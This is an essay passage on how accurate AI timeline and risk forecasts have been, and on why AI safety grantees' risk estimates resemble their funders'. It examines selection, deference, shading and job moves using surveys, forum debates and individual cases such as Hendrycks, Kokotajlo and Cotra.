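If top-expert-dominating AI arrived in 2028, Cotra's 2020 median would be 24 years too late, her 2022 median 12 years, the MIRI median that Bensinger heard 8 years, and Lifland's January 2026 median 7 years. The MIRI median would be four years closer than Cotra's 2022 median, but that difference would be smaller than the eight-year error they shared. Comparing medians is also slightly unfair. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 15% chance of arrival by 2030, so arrival in 2028 would be surprising on her figures but wouldn't refute them.

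Her shorter-range forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In December 2024, while still at Open Philanthropy, she predicted AI's test scores for the end of 2025 and overestimated nearly all of them. She underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting about $17 billion a year where the organisers counted $30.5 billion. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was reaching the tasks she had listed in her January predictions about 30–50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her forecast, while organising events and making videos were roughly on schedule.

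The AI Futures Project initially expected too much progress, unlike most other forecasters, who expected too little. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but the figure isn't flattering.

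In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored a wider set of forecasts over 18 months, including his own.

| What | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
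| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with actual progress at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so people who predicted early arrival dates shouldn't get credit for everything.

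He didn't score funders and grantees as groups. Judged by the published dates, the grantees did better, because MIRI and the AI Futures Project both forecast earlier dates than Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. Their lead isn't large and depends on a few people, and none of the forecast AGI dates has arrived. Lifland also moved his median four years later during 2025, just before the evidence began to favor earlier dates, so his November 2025 forecast would score noticeably worse than his April one.

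## Working out why grantees agree with their funders or differ

A grantee and a funder may give the same estimate for several reasons. They may have seen the same evidence, or the funder may have picked a like-minded applicant. The grantee may trust the funder's judgement, or want to please it. The funder may also have learned the number from the grantee. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things about when people change their minds, what they say in private and what rejected applicants think. Very little of the data needed to tell them apart is public.

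### Shared evidence and shared writings

If evidence drives the estimates, people with different funders should revise them at about the same time. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have roughly fit this pattern. In a reply to Yudkowsky, someone who appears to be Holden Karnofsky quoted his 2021 estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. He now puts the chance above 50% by "2031 or so". In 2026, the AI Futures Project, which has different donors, also brought its forecast dates forward because AI was improving faster than it had expected.

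People can reach different answers from the same evidence, though. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI in Oxford, asked colleagues to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each future year, without seeing one another's curves. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Ord listed the resulting medians, including his own: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their median is 2034, about 18 years earlier than the median in the report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy three years later. FHI's staff had not taken their dates from Cotra's report, since it came later, and Open Philanthropy still gave FHI a £13.4 million award that started the year after the exercise.

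The real gap may have been smaller. William MacAskill, who was also in Oxford, recalls that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast, and that some of the organization's close advisers expected it within 10 to 20 years.

People who reason from the same writings can still disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, once rated Cotra's report as the best work on timelines and thought everyone else's forecasts should be variations on it. He put his own numbers into her framework and got about 2030, where she had about 2050. Jaan Tallinn, who funds Kokotajlo's project, mostly defers to its scenario. Part of Tallinn's view therefore comes from the work of another funder's researcher, through his own grantee, whose date was about two decades earlier than hers. It would be a mistake to treat the three as independent sources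 when they agree that the danger is near.

### Funders choosing people who think like them

A funder's grantees can mostly agree with it even if it has changed no one's mind. Suppose 100 people apply for grants, split evenly among five risk estimates, and the funder's own estimate is the middle one. The funder prefers applicants who seem reasonable to it, so it accepts most of those with estimates near its own and very few of the others.

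| Estimate | Applicants | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 15% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 30% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Among the applicants, 60% have an estimate between 15% and 60%, compared with 36 of the 40 grantees (90%). The median is 30% in both groups, so comparing medians would not reveal this selection at all. The mean falls only from 40% to about 36%, but the standard deviation drops from 31 points to 23.

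Deference could produce the same distribution of estimates among grantees. If the funder accepted eight people from each group by lottery, and 12 of the 16 grantees with extreme estimates later drifted into the three middle groups, four into each, there would again be 36 grantees in the middle and four at the extremes. But the rejected applicants would differ. If the funder selects grantees by their estimates, 36 of the 60 rejected applicants (60%) have extreme estimates. With the lottery, 24 of the 60 (40%) do, the same share as among all applicants.

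No AI safety funder seems to have published anything about the risk estimates of people it turned down. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy planned in its early days to publish the grants it decided against and explain why, but gave up the idea.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Funders and grantees mostly come from the same small community, so funders hardly need to ask about risk to get people who think like them. A forum user who checked the work histories of grantmakers at five AI safety funders could find only a handful with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism. Cotra said that if she had graduated in 2022 instead of 2016, she would probably have trained at MATS and tried to join a safety research group. Whether she started as a funder or a grantee therefore depended partly on when she graduated.

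Selection may also depend on what third parties think of an applicant. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post passed on a rumour that when Open Philanthropy staff consulted academics about AI grants, the academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and the staff worried about their own credibility. The commenter thought this fitted the first MIRI grant in 2016, when the funder chose the lowest amount in a range from $500,000 to $1.5 million, partly because of the signal it would send. If the rumour is true, MIRI's unpopularity reduced its funding for reasons separate from the funder's beliefs about AI. However, the same funder gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020.

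However, Luke Muehlhauser says Open Philanthropy has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. That rules out a strict test of belief but not a strong preference for people who agree, because the funder in the example could also point to grantees with estimates of 5% and 90%. To measure the preference, we would need to know how many people who disagreed with the funder applied.

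A funder that plans for several possible futures also has less reason to care about an applicant's best guess. Karnofsky says that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if advanced AI were only ten, five or three years away, although he thought it would probably take much longer. An applicant who expected AGI in five years could have been exactly who he wanted to fund for the five-year scenario.

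### Deference to a respected funder

People may adopt a funder's risk estimates because they think its staff are well informed. If so, those estimates should also influence people who have never had a grant.

There is some evidence that people interested in AI safety defer to funders' staff on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong said whose views on the subject they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. According to *Deference on AI timelines*, the two most common answers were the respondent's own inside view and Cotra, an employee of the biggest funder. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Karnofsky was in the next group, along with Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

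The survey has obvious weaknesses. Anyone could answer it, it didn't record how much weight people gave each source, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as deferring to an argument rather than agreeing with it. One reader suspected that some people claimed an inside view because it is embarrassing not to have one. Another admitted that even when they thought they had their own view, knowing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates heavily influenced it. These comments suggest that people deferred more than they reported.

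But Epoch AI, which depends on Coefficient for nearly all its donations, seems to have deferred to Cotra less than these readers did. A commenter compared the survey with Epoch's weighting of published forecasts and found that Epoch gave less weight to Cotra and more to two groups of forecasters, Samotsvety and Metaculus. If money were the main cause of deference, Epoch should have deferred to Cotra more than these readers did.

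A researcher who worked at CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, while Open Philanthropy funded it gave a similar account in reply to Yudkowsky. He once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a particular question, and they refused to tell him because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. He found this frustrating and argued that his colleagues were far too opinionated to do that. He agreed that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but he attributed this to its staff's reputation as good thinkers and compared it to the way Yudkowsky's followers defer to him. He thought both groups underestimate how much they defer.

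Refusing to answer can't have worked for long, since Cotra's and Joe Carlsmith's reports were public by 2021. Open Philanthropy kept trying to limit its influence in other ways. When it announced the winners of its 2023 essay contest, it warned researchers not to treat the choices as its settled preferences, and said that a different panel could reasonably have picked different essays.

Grantees could help by saying where their numbers come from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks anyone who gives a date to name the people they relied on, and suggests that this would also help discussions of p(doom). At least one forecaster publishes figures close to his own view before adjusting for other people's, so that those who defer to him don't count their own views twice. If most grantees did this, we could see whether their inside views were further from the funder's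 than their final estimates were, as we would expect if they were deferring.

### Shading a public figure

Shading means publishing an estimate different from your own. A grantee who shades to please a funder would publish an estimate closer to the funder's, whether their own is higher or lower.

Yudkowsky suspects that people around the big funders do something like this, and attributes their softer way of talking about superintelligence largely to what they can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser instead attributes it to different standards of confidence. In December 2025 Yudkowsky said that researchers know implicitly "where their bread is buttered", and that this and selection together explain the work that funders get, though he couldn't say how much each contributes.

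His example was that a funder can hire a group of superforecasters and be told that AI has a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter checked the 2022 forecasting tournament he seemed to have in mind and found that the superforecasters had put the chance at 5% or more. The same commenter had a better objection, which was that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have been more bullish. Cotra's report had predicted in 2020 that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030.

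Yudkowsky replied that the funder may have signalled which kind of disagreement it wanted, and pointed to the essay contest, where most of the prizes went to sceptics. The commenter answered that someone could just as easily argue that a funder wants more extreme people around to make its own position look moderate. This objection seems right, because if agreement and disagreement both show that grantees are flattering the funder, their published figures can't count against the theory. Yudkowsky did concede that he should believe somewhat more in honest but bad forecasters.

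After Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, was surprised that the survey's results were about the fourth highest of some 15 he had collected. One commenter suggested that people feel pressure not to give high figures in public, and gave himself as an example. After two conversations with people he thought high numbers would put off, he noticed that he had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low probabilities for transformative AI. He had also felt uneasy about answering 65% in an anonymous survey in 2020 because he expected a lot of respected people to say 10%, and the median did turn out to be 10%.

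Aird objected that if people hold back in public, anonymous surveys should give higher estimates than public ones. Three earlier anonymous surveys had all given estimates well below those in Bensinger's. The commenter replied that only the 2020 survey was a fair comparison, since another dated from 2008 and the third had asked machine learning researchers. Aird still thought something about Bensinger's survey must have attracted or encouraged high answers.

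Bensinger had several reasons for expecting public estimates to lean low. Someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. Pessimists may fear starting a panic or being accused of it. A view far from the normal one also takes more work to defend. His main reason was the impression he had formed over years of talking to people at various organisations, but nobody else can check that impression.

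These pressures come from the public and from colleagues, and apply as much to a funder's staff as to its grantees, so they would lower both sets of estimates without necessarily changing the gap between them. There is also pressure to sound more worried. One sceptic wrote that people in effective altruism face "massive social pressure" to take AI risk seriously, and that some who privately think it is nonsense say diplomatically that the danger is worrying. Another person replied that both pressures can exist, with sceptics toning down their views inside the movement and believers toning down theirs outside it. A third, who leans sceptical, said nobody had censored him, though people had mostly ignored his arguments. If everyone adjusts their stated views to suit their audience, a forum survey and a newspaper interview could distort the same person's estimate in opposite directions.

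### How the funder decides, and what critics risk

Whether grantees would benefit from shading their risk estimates depends on who makes the grant decision. Around the start of 2025, Muehlhauser and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Habryka said that for years Good Ventures had accepted practically every grant Open Philanthropy recommended, so outsiders could treat the two as one. He thought this had stopped being true over the previous year or two. Until late 2023, staff had told him that it would be very strange for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them considered much better than average. Muehlhauser denied that this had ever been a safe assumption. He said that AI staff disagree about which grants are good enough and that the organisation has never decided by majority vote.

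With no vote, an applicant thinking about shading has no average staff opinion to aim for. They would have to guess the views of one investigator, and perhaps the donor's as well.

Both men agreed that there are limits to what Good Ventures will fund. It had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said that he regularly recommended such work to other donors, that his organisation advised more than 20 of them, and that the shortage was of good projects, not money. Habryka didn't believe this. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, although he accepted that the share could be much lower for Muehlhauser's own team. In a later appeal to new donors, Coefficient Giving itself said that it needed them partly because Good Ventures is "not well-positioned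 to support" some areas and organisations.

Habryka also worried that staff would lean towards the donor's views. Open Philanthropy has to stay aligned with Good Ventures, so he expected its judgements to be least reliable where the donor has strong opinions connected with its reputation. That is plausible, but the only limits either man described were about politics and reputation, and neither suggested that Good Ventures had ever objected to an applicant's risk estimate, high or low.

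Habryka's "honest best guess" was that criticising Open Philanthropy makes a grant slightly less likely, and that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could hurt considerably more. Muehlhauser had written that disagreement with grantees is fine and normal. He followed up with a long list of staff and grantees publicly criticising leading AI companies, and withdrew two journalists from it when Habryka pointed out that they weren't grantees. The list is decent evidence that grantees can publicly criticise AI companies, but it doesn't address Habryka's point because hardly anything on it is criticism of the funder. Muehlhauser also said that most guesses about why his organisation declined a grant are wrong. If he is right, a critic who lost a grant over criticism would have no reliable way to tell.

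Later events are some evidence against a lasting penalty for criticism. Moskovitz now helps fund Lightcone Infrastructure and Lightcone Commons, where Yudkowsky is an evaluator, so two of Open Philanthropy's most outspoken critics receive his money or help direct it. But the money comes through channels other than Coefficient, and neither case shows what happens to less well-known critics.

### Funders learning from grantees

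Grantees can also influence their funders, in which case the grantee's estimate should change first and the funder's should follow. Tallinn is the clearest example, since he took up the subject after reading Yudkowsky.

This direction has probably become more important at Coefficient. Its Worldview Investigations team wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other jobs, and the division that handles AI now has little capacity for pure research. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it was Karnofsky who wanted staff to work out timelines and risks for themselves, and that under different leaders the organisation would probably have paid a place like FHI or Forethought to do it. She spent much of 2025 helping Emily Oehlsen, the new head of catastrophic risk work, understand what earlier grants had achieved and what the organisation expected to happen with AI.

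People also carry views between grantees and funders when they change jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank it had supported early on, would oversee the funder's work on US AI policy. Muehlhauser ran MIRI before he became a grantmaker.

The dates fit the explanation that the funder listened to FHI, but they also fit others. Cotra's median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and Karnofsky's from 2060 to about 2031, both towards what FHI's staff had said privately in 2017. The same shifts would have happened if people at the funder had ignored FHI and just watched AI improve. It would be much stronger evidence if a funder changed its estimate shortly after a grantee published something, during a period of little AI progress.

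### The same person before and after

The most direct test is to follow one person through a change in who pays them. Shading predicts that an estimate will move towards a new funder when the grant arrives and away again when it ends. Selection predicts that the estimate will already be close and stay put. These are the cases with at least some data:

| Person | What changed | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
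| Dan Hendrycks | Open Philanthropy funded his organisation from late 2022 and made its last grant in October 2023 | Reportedly about 20%, around 2021 | Over 80%, December 2023 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Tallinn funded his project in 2025 | 65%, several years earlier | 70%, July 2026 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Moved from MIRI to the funder's staff | Inside view: everyone probably dies or loses all power | The same |
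| Joe Carlsmith | Left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 | Above 10%, May 2022 | "Double-digit", November 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Left Coefficient for METR | No overall figure | No overall figure |
| Caleb Watney | Left a grantee for Coefficient in July 2026 | No known figure | No known figure |

Hendrycks's estimate changed most, rising by an odds ratio of 16. The later figure dates from after his main funder's final grant, when he had no renewal to protect, so the rise is what we'd expect if he had been understating the risk. But the earlier figure is from before the funding started, so the table has no estimate from the period when he would have had a reason to understate it. GPT-4 also came out between the two dates, which could explain the rise. A single estimate from early 2023 would be much more informative.

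Kokotajlo's two estimates differ by an odds ratio of about 1.3, well within ordinary noise, although the questions differed slightly. Tallinn's grant seems not to have changed his view. Muehlhauser's stable view would be the best evidence here if he had written it down in 2010, but we have only his recollection from about 15 years later.

Cotra has made precise forecasts for years, and her job at METR is to assess the risk of losing control of advanced AI. She would be the ideal case, but she has apparently not published an unconditional estimate of that risk while in either job. Her forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't help much either. While still at the funder, and midway through a trial period at METR, she expected AI to beat the best human experts at all computer-based work, probably in the early 2030s. If her forecast has changed since, it would be hard to tell whether the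 new job or the rapid progress in AI was the reason.

Her reasons for moving had little to do with risk estimates. She wanted to research questions in more depth than grantmaking allowed, had struggled with managing people, and had found the job harder after Karnofsky left. But she also thought Open Philanthropy had to be "a lot more risk averse" about speaking in public than many of its grantees, because so many projects would suffer if opponents brought it down. So some gaps between a funder and its grantees may come from the funder's caution, even if the grantees are being frank. If that caution extends to risk estimates, former staff should sound more alarmed than they did before they left. Carlsmith's "above 10%" and "double-digit" cover the same range, so we can't tell from them whether he did.

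Anonymous answers give some support to this idea. Three of the four Open Philanthropy staff in Bensinger's survey gave at least 35%, while the best-known public estimate from a colleague was Carlsmith's 5%. At FHI, the anonymous and public figures were closer. Ord had publicly put the risk from AI at 10%, and his colleagues' anonymous median was 15%, an odds ratio of 1.6. Neither comparison is between one person's public and anonymous answers, and the questions differed.

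An experiment would be a better test of whether grantees adjust their answers to please funders. Survey organisers could randomly tell half the respondents that funders will see their names and answers, and promise the other half anonymity. If grantees do adjust their answers, the first half's answers should cluster more tightly around the funders' known figures. Among the 59 people who published their answers to the 2026 summit survey, the standard deviation was 24 points, so splitting a group of that size in two would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 18 points. The organisers would probably miss smaller shifts. They would probably also miss shifts from both ends towards the middle, unless they compared the spread of the two halves as well as their averages.
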